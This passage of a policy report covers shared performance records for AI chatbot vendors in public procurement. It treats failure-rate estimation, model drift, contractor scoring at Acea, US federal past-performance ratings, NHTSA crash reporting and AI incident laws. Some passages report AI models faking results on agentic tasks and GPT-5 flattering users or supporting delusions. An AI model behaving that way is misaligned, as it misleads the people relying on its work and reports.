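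If the operator knew the reporting rates, it could divide each vendor's recorded failures by its rate. That would give 50 for both vendors (40 ÷ 0.8 for C and 10 ÷ 0.2 for D). In practice it has to estimate the rates. An outside assessor could look for failures at a random selection of D's deployments and check how many were already in the record. If the assessor found 20 failures and 4 were in the record, the estimated reporting rate would be 20%. But with a sample of only 20 failures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 42%, which puts D's total between about 24 and 124. That range is too wide to rank D against C, but buyers would know not to trust the recorded count of 10.

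A random sample of answers avoids this problem for common errors, but it doesn't work well for rare failures. If one answer in 10,000 discloses someone's personal details, a sample of 300 will almost certainly miss it. The record will have to rely on reports of such failures, so a low count is weak evidence that they are rare. A rising count can also be misleading, since it may only mean that customers have started to check.

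### Pulling small records towards the average

A vendor with few contracts can look terrible or perfect by chance. Suppose Vendor E had 6 failures in 300 contracts (2%) and Vendor F had 1 in 10 (10%). The score in the 2025 defence bills would have scaled failures by a company's number of contracts, which by itself would make F look five times as bad as E. But one failure in ten contracts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.3% to 45%.

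The standard remedy is to start every vendor with an imaginary record that matches the average for the market, then add its real results. If the average is 3%, the operator could start each vendor with 3 failures in 100 contracts:

- Vendor E: (6 + 3) ÷ (300 + 100) = 2.3%
- Vendor F: (1 + 3) ÷ (10 + 100) = 3.6%

E's estimate barely moves because E has plenty of real evidence. F's moves most of the way to the average, and F still comes out worse. As F wins more contracts, the imaginary hundred will matter less.

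An imaginary record of 100 contracts implies that vendors' true failure rates have a standard deviation of about 1.7 percentage points. If the standard deviation were about five points, the imaginary record should be only about ten contracts long, and F's estimate would be 6.5%. The operator can estimate the right length from the spread of failure rates among vendors with long records, and should publish it.

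This method is fair to newcomers because it rates a start-up with no contracts as average, but it can also protect a bad one. A vendor that failed on 3 of its first 10 contracts would have an estimated failure rate of only 5.5%, which understates how alarming that start is. The record should therefore show the raw counts beside the estimate and list serious events separately, because a buyer needs to know that a chatbot disclosed someone's case file, however good the vendor's average is.

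### How long a record stays useful

All these methods combine old results with new ones, which makes sense only if the product is still much the same. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, got worse in the spring of 2026 without any change to the names of its models. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* identifies three causes:

| Change | Started | Ended |
|---|---|---|
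| Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning, to make the tool faster | 4 March | 7 April |
| A bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions | 26 March | 10 April |
| A new instruction told the model to keep its text short | 16 April | 20 April |

Each of the three problems lasted less than five weeks, so an annual average would have hidden them. Customers who used the same models through Anthropic's developer interface were unaffected, so buyers could not have used their reports to judge the quality of Claude Code.

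Anthropic itself had trouble seeing the decline. The early complaints were hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in feedback, and its internal tests didn't reproduce the problems at first. Anthropic later found that the instruction to be brief had lowered the score on one test by 3%. A drop of that size is hard to detect. If a tool's success rate fell from 80% to 77%, a tester would need to check about 2,900 independent tasks before the change and 2,900 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

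Products also improve without notice. In October 2025, *LLM Spirals of Delusion* tested GPT-5 through its developer interface, using 14 opening prompts from a benchmark that had tested it in August. In August, harmful behaviour (such as flattery and support for delusions) had been about ten times as common as helpful behaviour (such as disagreeing with the user). In October the ratio was roughly reversed, under the same model name. GPT-4o gave roughly the same results both times, so differences in how the two teams ran the test probably don't explain the reversal. Fourteen conversations are a small sample, but a buyer who relied on the August result in October would have been judging a version that was no longer on sale.

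Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, measured how often such changes happen. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the letter "x" to 189 hosted models from ten providers and recorded the probabilities each model gave to its possible first words. A lasting shift in those probabilities suggested that something had changed. At six of the providers, they detected between 0.8 and 2.2 changes per model per year. If changes arrive at random at those rates, a hosted model has between a one-third and a two-thirds chance of changing within six months.

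The method costs about 14 cents a year per model, so the record's operator could easily afford it. It can't show whether a change made the answers better or worse, and it also picks up changes in hardware or software that may not matter to a buyer. It needs probabilities that only 23% of the hosted models Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a popular gateway, provided. Where it works, it would be a good signal that agencies should recheck their answers.

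An apparent change also has to be larger than the model's normal inconsistency. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which found large changes on several tasks. That comparison also measured how often the same version's answers changed when it was asked again, and got 2.8% and 7.0%. *A Calibrated Instrument* criticises the comparison and several later studies for not stating how small a change they could detect.

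Some products change more slowly. Dutta and colleagues kept their sepsis model fixed from March to August 2024 and found no drift in its weekly results. Old versions can also stay in use for years. According to Epic, 95 health care organisations were using the second version of its sepsis model in August 2025, while more than 100 still used the first. A report on the first version was still relevant to the organisations using it, so an expiry date based only on a report's age would have deleted useful evidence.

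Giving older reports less weight when the product changes would be better. Suppose agencies found 24 wrong answers in 600 under the old version (4%) and have so far found 10 in 100 under the new one (10%). Giving the old results a quarter of their weight turns them into 6 in 150, and the combined estimate is 16 in 250, or 6.4%. The quarter is arbitrary, but the operator could base the weight on how much error rates changed when this vendor and others released earlier versions. If a random recheck showed a clear break, as in the sample entry, the old results should get almost no weight.

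Pooling helps most just after a change, when nobody has much evidence. If the benefits vendor releases a version every two months and each of its forty customers checks 100 answers a month, the pool will hold 8,000 checked answers by the time the next version arrives. If a rival's pool is the same size, a reader could distinguish an error rate of 2% from one of about 3.6% or higher, even after allowing for the resemblance between answers from the same site. Two counties comparing 200 answers each could distinguish 2% only from about 8% or higher, even if their sites were identical. But the full pooled result would arrive just as the vendor replaced that version, so agencies need to send in their checks every week or two, not at the end of the year.

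*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists the best frequency for monitoring among the questions that experts have not settled. The best frequency probably differs between parts of an entry. An error rate describes one version in one setting and can go out of date overnight. How quickly a vendor fixes faults and whether it warns customers before a change depend more on its staff and habits, which usually outlast a model. The federal practice of using evaluations for three years after a contract ends would suit that part of the record much better than the error rates.

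## Using the record when choosing a vendor

A shared vendor record is worth its cost only if buyers who use it get better work or pay less for the same work. Few researchers have measured this. In *Past performance and entry in procurement*, Butler, Carbone and colleagues (2020) knew of only two closely related studies from outside the laboratory, and neither concerned US federal ratings. Studies that link a contractor's CPARS grades to its results on later contracts are hard to find, and the best evidence comes from an Italian utility.

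### An Italian utility that scored its suppliers

Acea supplies electricity and water to about 1.6 million customers in the Rome area. It hires contractors to maintain its power grid, and after some fatal accidents it changed how it inspected their work. *Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes* (Andreyanov, Decarolis and colleagues, 2023) follows the results for ten years.

From October 2007, Acea's engineers checked work sites against a list of 136 items, such as protective equipment, materials and warning signs. They marked each item as a pass, a fail or impossible to inspect. Acea chose the sites at random each week, and chose each team of three inspectors at random from about twelve engineers, to limit corruption and bias. Each contractor's index, between 0 and 1, was the share of checks it had passed in the previous twelve months, weighted by the importance of each item.

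In December 2007 Acea told its contractors what the index was for. It planned to stop awarding contracts on price alone and to give each bid a score:

0.75 × (1 − price ÷ maximum price) + 0.25 × index

Under this formula, a contractor with an index of 0.9 could bid higher than a contractor with an index of 0.8, by about 3.3% of the maximum price, and still tie.

Contractors passed about 25% of the checks before the announcement, more than 80% by the time of the first scored auction, and about 90% from then until 2017. They went from most likely to fail the items with the most weight in the index to most likely to pass them, so they were probably working to improve their scores and not just reacting to inspectors with tablets.

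Acea's customers also had fewer and shorter blackouts than customers of other Italian utilities, which suggests that the contractors did not neglect everything that wasn't on the list. The time each customer spent in long blackouts fell by about 43 minutes a year. (The paper gives this figure in hours, but its estimate that the reduction was worth €6.6 million a year works only with minutes.) Leaks did not fall in Acea's water network, where it had not introduced the new inspections.

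Acea does not seem to have paid more for the better work. After allowing for trends at other utilities, Andreyanov and colleagues found that winning contractors' discounts grew by 6 to 7% of the maximum price after the announcement, when firms needed to win contracts to be inspected. The discounts shrank once most firms had good scores, then grew when scoring began. The researchers suggest that low-cost firms now had to compete with high-quality ones, which reduced profits. In their model, scoring raised the winner's costs from 71.1% to 71.6% of the maximum price but cut its profit from 1.8% to 1.6%. The net effect on price was too small to distinguish from zero.

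It is less clear that using the ratings to award contracts caused the improvement, because most of it came before the first scored auction. Acea used the formula only from mid-2010 to mid-2011, then dropped it after suppliers complained and lawyers questioned whether it was legal. Contractors kept passing about 90% of checks for six more years, even though Acea had gone back to awarding contracts on price. By then inspectors could suspend a job if they found major problems. The inspections, the expected reward and the threat of suspension may all have helped, but the study can't separate their effects.

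Acea also had trained inspectors who applied one checklist to every supplier. Forty counties that each check their own chatbot would have no such inspectors unless the record's operator sent an assessor to a random sample of them. The Italian results therefore support paying for those spot checks more than they support any particular scoring formula.

### A laboratory market with a newcomer

If a contractor had fewer than seven inspections in the past year, Acea gave it the average index of the bidders in that auction. In a study with 243 participants in Rome, Butler and colleagues tested how much such rules matter.

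Participants played a game of three auctions in groups of three. Two established firms bid in every auction. The lowest bidder won and chose whether to deliver high quality, at a cost of €2, or low quality, at €1.50. A third firm, which could produce low quality for €0.125, could enter the last auction or take €1 for staying out. In some versions, a firm that had delivered high quality received double its bid if it won the next auction. The versions also differed in the bonus that the newcomer received if it won.

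| | No ratings | Ratings, no bonus for newcomer | Ratings, 50% bonus for newcomer | Ratings, 100% bonus for newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers who entered | 61% | 42% | 69% | 67% |
| Winners who delivered high quality | 11% | 51% | 48% | 49% |
| Buyer's average payment | €1.90 | €2.08 | €1.98 | €2.14 |

Ratings made high quality more than four times as common. Fewer newcomers entered when they started with nothing, but this drop was not statistically significant, and only 42 people played that version. The increases in entry in the last two versions were significant. The 50% bonus looks like the best compromise, since the buyer's extra cost was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

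This market was much simpler than a real one because everyone could see exactly what quality each winner had delivered, and nobody could file a false report. The game also ended after the third auction, so its winners had no reason to deliver high quality, and few did. Butler and colleagues therefore showed that ratings need not keep newcomers out, but they did not show that newcomers would do good work.

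### How federal officials use their ratings

US agencies have to consider past performance in most large competitions, but it often has little influence on the result. GAO examined 62 solicitations for its 2009 audit, and past performance was the most important factor apart from cost, or tied for most important, in 38% of them. However, more than 60% of the contracting officers GAO interviewed said it rarely or never decided who won. Many preferred to rely on price or the bidder's technical approach, which they considered more objective. They had trouble judging whether an old contract was relevant to the new one, and too little time to find and analyse the reports.

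The audit is old and its sample was not representative. Some agencies have since given past performance more weight. Federal News Network reported that GSA assigned past performance 40% of the points for Alliant 2, a $65 billion IT contract opened to bids in 2016. But three years later, agencies were still telling the consulting group GovConRx that evaluations lacked the detail and accuracy they needed to choose a contractor.

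Rejecting a vendor because of its bad record can push it to change how it works. Air Force officials told GAO about a contractor that lost a follow-on contract worth over $1 billion, mainly because it had done poorly on the previous one. The company then changed its management and procedures. This is a single anecdote from the buyer's side, but the company responded as Kelman hoped vendors would when he argued for using past performance.

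Reading the reports also takes a lot of work. According to FedScoop's *DHS tests AI for making sense of contractor past-performance data*, CPARS held more than a million records on 60,000 contractors. Officials could filter the records by contract value or date, but a search often still returned hundreds of reports, which they had to open one PDF at a time. Polly Hall, who ran Homeland Security's Procurement Innovation Lab, worried that officials would miss the one passage that mattered.

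Around 2020, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) paid nine companies to build AI prototypes that could find and summarise relevant evaluations of contractors' past performance. Ten more agencies joined for a second phase with seven of the tools, according to FedScoop's *DHS advances AI project improving use of contractor past performance data*. Agencies would be able to set their own weights for criteria such as cost control. One official expected contracting staff to need training before they accepted information filtered by AI.

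Current language models can read hundreds of reports in minutes, so the volume of text should no longer be a serious obstacle. But many CPARS narratives contain little detail, and no search tool can recover what an official never wrote down. A record of AI vendors' performance would be easier to search if it had separate fields for versions, dates and error rates. Officials should still read the entries behind any summary that affects a decision, because vendors write some of the text in the record and could phrase their replies to influence the model that summarises them.

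Officials may also avoid relying on past performance because losing bidders can challenge their judgement. GAO rules on many of these challenges, and the Court of Federal Claims hears others. Miller & Chevalier counted the decisions that dealt with how an agency had evaluated past performance:

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024, to mid-November |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | 61 | 52 | 38 |
| Court of Federal Claims | 35 | 16 | 10 |

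The law firm does not give the total number of decisions or say how often the bidder won, so the counts can't show how risky it is to rely on past performance. They also leave out disputes that ended without a decision. Judges defer heavily to agencies' evaluations of past performance, which the Court of Federal Claims wrote in a 2023 case deserve a "triple whammy of deference". An official who states the method in advance and follows it has a fairly low risk of losing in court, though defending even a weak challenge takes time.

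### Choosing between three chatbot vendors

Suppose the forty-first agency, the county welfare department, gets bids from three vendors. Vendor V has a long, mixed record, Vendor W has a short, clean one, and Vendor X has never sold a chatbot. The county will pay at most $100,000 a year. It gives each bid a price score, the percentage by which the bid is below $100,000, and each vendor a record score, the percentage of its deployments that had no serious failure in the past year.

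| | Bid | Price score | Deployments without a serious failure | Record score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor V | $80,000 | 20 | 34 of 40 | 85 |
| Vendor W | $78,000 | 22 | 3 of 3 | 100 |
| Vendor X | $75,000 | 25 | No deployments | ? |

The county has to decide what to enter for Vendor X. It could enter zero, or follow Acea and enter 92.5, the average of the other two. It could also pull all three records towards the market average, as an operator would for small records. If 75% of all deployments have no serious failure, and each vendor starts with an imaginary record of 15 good deployments out of 20, the record scores become 81.7 for V, 78.3 for W and 75 for X.

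The county also has to choose how much weight to give the record. This table shows the winner under each combination, with the total scores of V, W and X in that order.

| How the county treats the records | Record counts for 25% | Record counts for 50% |
|---|---|---|
| No record counts as zero | W wins (36.3, 41.5, 18.8) | W wins (52.5, 61.0, 12.5) |
| No record gets the other bidders' average | X wins (36.3, 41.5, 41.9) | W wins (52.5, 61.0, 58.8) |
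| All records move towards the market average | X wins (35.4, 36.1, 37.5) | V wins (50.8, 50.1, 50.0) |

Each vendor wins somewhere in the table, although the bids and records never change. The first two methods are clearly flawed because both treat W's three deployments as proof of perfection, and the second also gives X, which has no deployments, a better record than V, which has served 34 agencies well. The third method is the most defensible, but its result depends on the length of the imaginary record. If that record were 4 deployments long instead of 20, W would beat V at the 50% weight.

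The county should therefore publish its method and weights before it opens the bids. Otherwise an official could pick whichever method favours a preferred vendor and still appear to follow a formula. When totals are as close as 50.8 and 50.1, the county should treat them as a tie and decide on other grounds.

The county can base the weight of the record score on what a failure would cost. One point on the price score is worth $1,000, and one point on the record score means the chance of a serious failure is roughly one percentage point lower. If a failure would cost the county $100,000 in staff time, corrections and missed payments, a point on the record score is also worth $1,000, and the two scores should count equally. If a failure would cost about $33,000, the record should count for 25% and price for 75%.

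A single record score also hides which deployments failed. Suppose only eight of V's forty customers have complicated housing rules and many Spanish speakers, as the county does, and four of those eight had a serious failure. If the market average for such customers is also 75%, V's adjusted score falls from 81.7 to 67.9, and V ranks last at either weight. The county would learn more by reading those eight entries than by adjusting the formula.

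The county can also use the entries after it has chosen a vendor. If vendor V's customers often waited two months for repairs, the county can still hire V, but it should insist on a maximum repair time and a payment for each week beyond it.

### Newcomers and difficult customers

Buyers who rely on records tend to favour vendors that already have customers. If the county counts a missing record as zero and gives the record a 25% weight, Vendor X has to bid less than about $44,700 to beat W's bid of $78,000. At a 50% weight, X couldn't win even if it bid $0.

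European Union rules long barred public buyers from comparing bidders' past performance, with minor exceptions. According to Butler and colleagues, regulators feared that buyers would use such comparisons to favour local incumbents. US senators have also worried that small firms would lose out. In response, GAO reviewed dozens of federal procurements in 2011 and found only one in which bidders lacked relevant past performance. This may mean that agencies rarely shut newcomers out, or that newcomers had stopped bidding.

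The Italian evidence is also unclear. At Acea, 36 of the 70 firms that had bid before the announcement never bid again, and only three new firms appeared. But the 36 left gradually, with no sudden drop after the announcement, and each auction still attracted about eleven bids.

Established AI vendors should have less of an advantage over start-ups than established builders do, because each new model makes most of a vendor's old error rates out of date. Their service records still apply, though, and a start-up can't match those.

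Records can also make vendors avoid difficult customers. The best-known evidence comes from heart surgery. In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania published report cards on the death rates of bypass patients, adjusted for how ill the patients were. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly heart patients in those two states with those elsewhere and found that doctors and hospitals had become more selective about whom they operated on. Patients were also better matched to hospitals, but on balance the report cards led to higher spending and worse health, particularly for sicker patients.

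Adjusting for illness did not prevent this, probably because a surgeon can see risks that the official forms leave out. A chatbot vendor may similarly learn during a sales visit that a county's policy manual is a mess, which no field in the record would capture. The vendor could then quote a very high price or decline to bid, and the county that most needs help would have the fewest offers.

A state could reduce this problem by negotiating one contract that obliges the vendor to serve any county at the agreed price. It should also track which counties get no bids. Adjusting better for hard questions would also help, but vendors will usually know something about a customer that is not on the form.

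### What can stand in for a record

The simplest protection for newcomers is a neutral score, which US rules have offered since the 1990s to firms with no relevant history. Its main weakness is that a vendor with a below-neutral record would gain by closing and reopening under another name. The record's operator should therefore carry a company's entries over to any new company with the same owners and product.

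A vendor new to government may also have private customers. Section 824 of the 2026 defence act requires new guidance on accepting commercial work as past performance, including how to verify it. The section also calls for examples and templates where appropriate. According to Briefing Papers, one way to verify the work is to require the people who give references to attest that the references are authentic.

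Attestation would catch invented customers, but the vendor would still choose which real ones to offer. A buyer should ask for the full customer list and choose the references itself. If 10 of a vendor's 40 customers are unhappy, three randomly chosen references will include at least one of them 59% of the time, and five will do so 78%.

Section 824 also covers demonstrations and tests for requirements "without much precedent". The benefits chatbot might not qualify because it now has forty customers, but the provision could help an agency that wanted AI for a new purpose. The same section directed the department to look for rules that unnecessarily keep out small firms and newcomers, and to make appropriate changes by December 2027.

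A test can supply some of the information a record would contain. Suppose a testing company publishes how often AI models cheat on agentic tasks, for example by faking a result. A model from one vendor cheats in 1% of runs, while two models from another cheat in 8% and 60%.

Unlike customers' reports, results like these are available before anyone has bought a product, and they don't depend on a busy official filing a form. In this example, the gap between the second supplier's two models is also a reason not to rely on a supplier's general reputation. If Vendor X planned to use the model that cheats in 60% of runs in an agent that processes benefits applications, the county would have good reason to ask how X would prevent cheating.

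But such results, like GSA's own tests, would cover only the model, and not the vendor's instructions, documents, safeguards or service. Cheating by an agent is also a different problem from a chatbot's wrong answer about income limits.

The county can fill part of that gap with its own test. It could load its policy manual into all three chatbots and ask them 300 real questions from its telephone line, in English and Spanish. This would be better evidence of the current versions' accuracy than last year's entries from other counties. The test would identify a bad product but would not reliably rank good ones. If V got 18 answers wrong and X got 12, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about a quarter of the time even if the two were equally accurate. So the county should set a pass mark, for example by rejecting any chatbot with more than 30 wrong answers, and use the other factors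 to choose among those that pass.

The county could also test service by changing an income limit halfway through the trial and timing how long each vendor takes to update its answers. But a vendor that hopes to win a contract will respond faster than one that already has it. A trial of a few weeks can't show whether the vendor warns customers before it changes the model, or how it treats a small county when a larger customer has an urgent problem. It will also miss most rare failures. To learn about these things, the county needs reports from agencies that have used the product for months.

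For Vendor X, the county could use the test in place of past error rates and give a neutral score for service. If X wins, a six-month contract with a right to leave would limit the damage if its service is poor. The county should also keep its old telephone arrangements running during that period, and file an entry in the shared record at the end so that the next agency has some evidence about X.

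## Using the record in regulation

A county that reads the shared record can avoid a faulty chatbot or negotiate better terms, but the vendor's other customers still have the fault. A regulator can make the vendor repair it for everyone. To do so, the regulator has to notice that several buyers have the same problem, decide whom to inspect, order a fix and check that the fix worked.

### Tracing one failure through forty agencies

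In the sample entry, wrong answers tripled at one county after the chatbot's model changed from M-4 to M-5 on 8 July. Suppose nine of the vendor's forty customers report a drop in accuracy within a month, and the state's benefits department has the power to inspect vendors and order repairs.

Nine reports are clearly enough to make a pattern, but the department needs a rule for smaller numbers because agencies sometimes cause a drop themselves, for example by uploading an old manual. If each agency has a 2% chance of doing that in any month, three or more of the forty will report a drop by coincidence in about 5% of months. That is roughly one false alarm every two years for one product, but a regulator watching 500 products of this size would get about 23 a month. If the regulator waited for five reports, it would get about one false alarm every two months, but it would act more slowly on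 real failures. It could compromise by acting on five reports, or on three if the errors all began with the same model version.

The department should start its inspection with Supplier M if other products built on M-5 also got worse that month, and otherwise with the benefits vendor.

Inspectors should also visit agencies that reported nothing, because a missing report may mean either that the chatbot works or that nobody checked it. The department could send inspectors to four of the nine agencies that reported a drop and to four of the other 31, chosen at random. If three of the four agencies that reported nothing have the same errors, the fault probably affects most customers.

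The department's order should name the fault and the affected versions, set a deadline, and cover people the chatbot has already misled. The county's chatbot answered 15,000 questions while the fault lasted. About 1,800 of the answers were wrong, 1,200 more than there would have been at the old error rate. If all forty agencies were like the county, there would be 48,000 extra wrong answers. The vendor could search its logs for the topics the chatbot got wrong, so that agencies could correct their records and contact people where possible.

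Finally, assessors should check 300 random answers at each of the eight agencies, using the same definition of an error as before, rather than take the vendor's word that it has fixed the problem. They should check again after the next model change, because instructions rewritten for M-5 may not work with M-6.

### Crash reports for automated cars

The closest working example is a crash-reporting order that the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) first issued in 2021. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while the driver keeps watch. A company must report a crash if the system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before it.

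| Result of the crash | Automated driving | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | Within five days | Within five days |
| A vehicle towed away | Within five days | No report |
| Only property damage, usually above $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month | No report |

The deadlines run from the day the company receives "notice" of the crash. Notice can come from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, and the company must report even if it hasn't verified the facts. Late, incomplete or false reports can cost the company up to $27,874 per violation per day.

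The 2025 amendment reduced the paperwork. Usually only one company now reports each crash, and companies no longer send scheduled updates when they have nothing new to add. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) estimates that reporting will take companies 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319. The agency expects roughly 110 companies to report about 5,400 automated-driving crashes and 3,700 driver-assistance crashes a year.

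The amendment also ended the monthly report that companies had to file even when they had no crashes. That saves time, but a company with no crashes now looks the same as one that forgot to report. A record of AI vendors should keep a short "nothing to report" entry, which software could fill in with the number of questions asked.

### What the crash reports led to

The reports have helped NHTSA notice a pattern in crashes that were mostly minor. In May 2026 it opened an investigation into Avride, a company with about 200 automated cars, some of which carry Uber passengers. According to NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026), 16 crash reports prompted the investigation. Videos showed cars changing lanes into other vehicles, failing to slow for stopped traffic and hitting objects that partly blocked the lane. A person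 was in the driver's seat in every crash, and the only alleged injury was minor.

Avride recalled the software on 223 cars in August, but its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) suggests that the investigation didn't cause the main repair. Avride says that updates released between January and March had fixed the lane-changing fault, and that all its cars had them by 27 April, nine days before the investigation opened. However, the investigation made the company review the crashes together, alongside near misses and other data, and led to a public record of the defect. In July, Avride also added a collision warning for the person in the driver's seat, but the report doesn't indicate whether it would have done so without the investigation.

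NHTSA asked Avride for eight quarterly status reports on the repair, followed by three annual ones, in its reply to the company, *ADS Software May Cause Unexpected Vehicle Movement* (2026). Because these reports come from Avride, they are weaker evidence than a fall in crashes per mile would be. Avride has said that its incidents have steadily declined relative to its mileage, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*, but the data collected under the crash-reporting order do not include the mileage needed to check this.

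Even a simple test of whether the fix worked depends on the missing mileage. Avride counted 21 incidents over five months, or about four a month. If the cars drove as much as before and were no safer, a month without incidents would happen by chance only about 1.5% of the time. If they drove half as much and were still no safer, it would happen about 12% of the time.

A larger investigation began with four reported crashes of Teslas using the company's Full Self-Driving software in poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes how the agency opened the investigation in October 2024, covering about 2.4 million cars, and moved it to a more detailed stage in March 2026. By then the agency had identified nine incidents, one of them fatal. Tesla reported the fatal crash seven months after it happened, and the next day began developing an update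 to the software that detects poor visibility. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that preparing the report prompted the work. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine incidents.

Regulators also look for faults that several companies share. In July 2026, the head of NHTSA told self-driving car companies to quickly address a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles (Claims Journal, *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says*, 2026). A car can block an ambulance without hitting anything, so crash reports would miss many such incidents. Two months earlier, NHTSA had declined to require reports of near misses because of the extra work. A list of events for AI systems could similarly miss a problem that affects every vendor.

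### Why the crash counts can't rank companies

NHTSA describes its crash-reporting order as an early-warning mechanism, not a source of "apples-to-apples" comparisons. Its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a company may report more crashes simply because it has more vehicles or drives them further. In 2026, the agency refused requests to collect total mileage, saying that this would change the purpose of the order and add to the work, and that it can ask for mileage during an investigation. That is reasonable if the only aim is to find defects, but without mileage the crash counts are nearly useless to a buyer comparing vendors.

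Companies also differ in how many of their crashes they find out about. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and makes recommendations, examined two fatal crashes of Fords in hands-free mode. According to NTSB's *Highway Investigation Report HIR-26-02*, Ford learned of one from an online forum nearly two weeks later, and of the other about a month later, when investigators contacted it. The cars sent Ford some driving data, but no direct report of a crash. Ford told NHTSA once it knew, as the order required, but the reports still came weeks after the crashes.

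A company that detects crashes well can therefore look worse than one that doesn't. Fortune (2026) reported that NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said it was unfair to think Tesla's system was worse because of its high crash count, since Tesla was much better at reporting. But in *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA told Tesla it was auditing the company because numerous reports had come several months or more after the crashes. According to a letter from Senator Markey's office, a car may also send Tesla no data if a crash is severe enough to destroy its communications, so the count could miss some of the worst crashes.

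NTSB (2026) recommended that NHTSA require new cars with driver assistance to notify their makers of reportable crashes. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* proposes a broader duty, under which any company technically able to monitor its vehicles would have to identify and report incidents. The chatbot record needs a similar rule, because a vendor that only had to report errors it knew about could avoid reporting by never checking the chatbot's answers.

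Redactions weaken the public data further. Companies may claim confidentiality for the software version, whether the car was operating in its intended conditions, and the written account of the crash. NHTSA can't share the redacted information even with state governments. A buyer who can't see the version or the written account may be unable to tell whether a fault is still in the product, so a vendor record should not let vendors hide either. Vendors could still ask the record's operator to remove a specific trade secret.

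### Reports on medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a much larger database, MAUDE, of problems with medical devices. Manufacturers generally have to report an event within 30 days of learning of it. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examines how often manufacturers met that deadline between September 2019 and December 2022.

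According to the summary in Becker's Hospital Review, *1 in 3 FDA safety reports filed late*, 13.6% of more than 4.4 million reports were late. Over two-thirds of the late reports, roughly 400,000, came more than six months after the manufacturer knew of the event. Nearly a third of all reports were late or had missing or invalid dates. Three manufacturers accounted for about half of the late reports, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *About One Third of Medical Device Adverse Events* (2025). A regulator could therefore remove much of the delay by inspecting three companies, though their share of late reports might only reflect their size if they also file about half of all reports.

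The database is even harder to use for AI. By August 2024 the FDA had authorised 950 devices with AI functions, but *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* questions how well a system built for all devices captures the particular problems of AI. A nurse will notice a broken pump, but if a sepsis model misses a few more patients each month, no single event may look unusual. The labels are also coarse. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* sorts the reports into 27 broad problem categories, only one of them specifically about software, so a program that crashed and one that made wrong predictions could get the same label.

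MAUDE also doesn't record how often people use a device. *Adverse Event Landscape of Pulsed Field Ablation Catheters*, a study of heart devices, therefore warns that its figures can't show which product is riskier. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* (2025) quotes an editorial in which researchers argue for active surveillance based on data from routine care. For the chatbot, this would mean relying mainly on logs and random samples.

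### Reporting duties for AI companies

Several laws now require AI companies to report incidents, or soon will. They mostly concern severe harm or the most capable models.

| Duty | Who acts | What triggers it | Who receives the information | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's provider | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | National authorities | 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone systems, after a postponement |
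| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | The model's provider | Serious incidents involving the model | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 |
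| White House accord | Six companies, voluntarily | No incident needed; companies hire outside auditors | Not yet clear | Auditors due by 31 December 2026 |

Of existing rules, the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems come closest to a vendor record. A provider must normally report a serious incident within 15 days, or sooner for deaths and the most serious disruptions. Buyers who identify a serious incident must tell the provider and the authorities. The provider must also collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life, which the Act calls post-market monitoring. These duties were to start on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028.

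Even then, the duties might not apply to a European version of the benefits chatbot. Under the Act, systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits are high-risk, but a chatbot that only answers questions probably wouldn't be. If it were high-risk, the provider would hold the monitoring data, and other buyers would have no general right to read it.

California gives developers 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York will give them 72 hours. California exempts the reports from its public-records law. Its annual summaries, which start in 2027, will be anonymised, so buyers can't use them to compare companies. An out-of-date income limit would not trigger a report in either state.

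The accord is a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. According to a December 2026 Reuters report, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Hiring an auditor doesn't give customers a right to read the findings, and a good audit of Supplier M's controls might reveal nothing about the benefits vendor.

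None of these measures would help the forty-first agency much. It could get a little more from them if its contract required the vendor to forward, as far as the law allows, any incident report that the vendor or its model supplier files about the product.

### Punishing failures or learning from them

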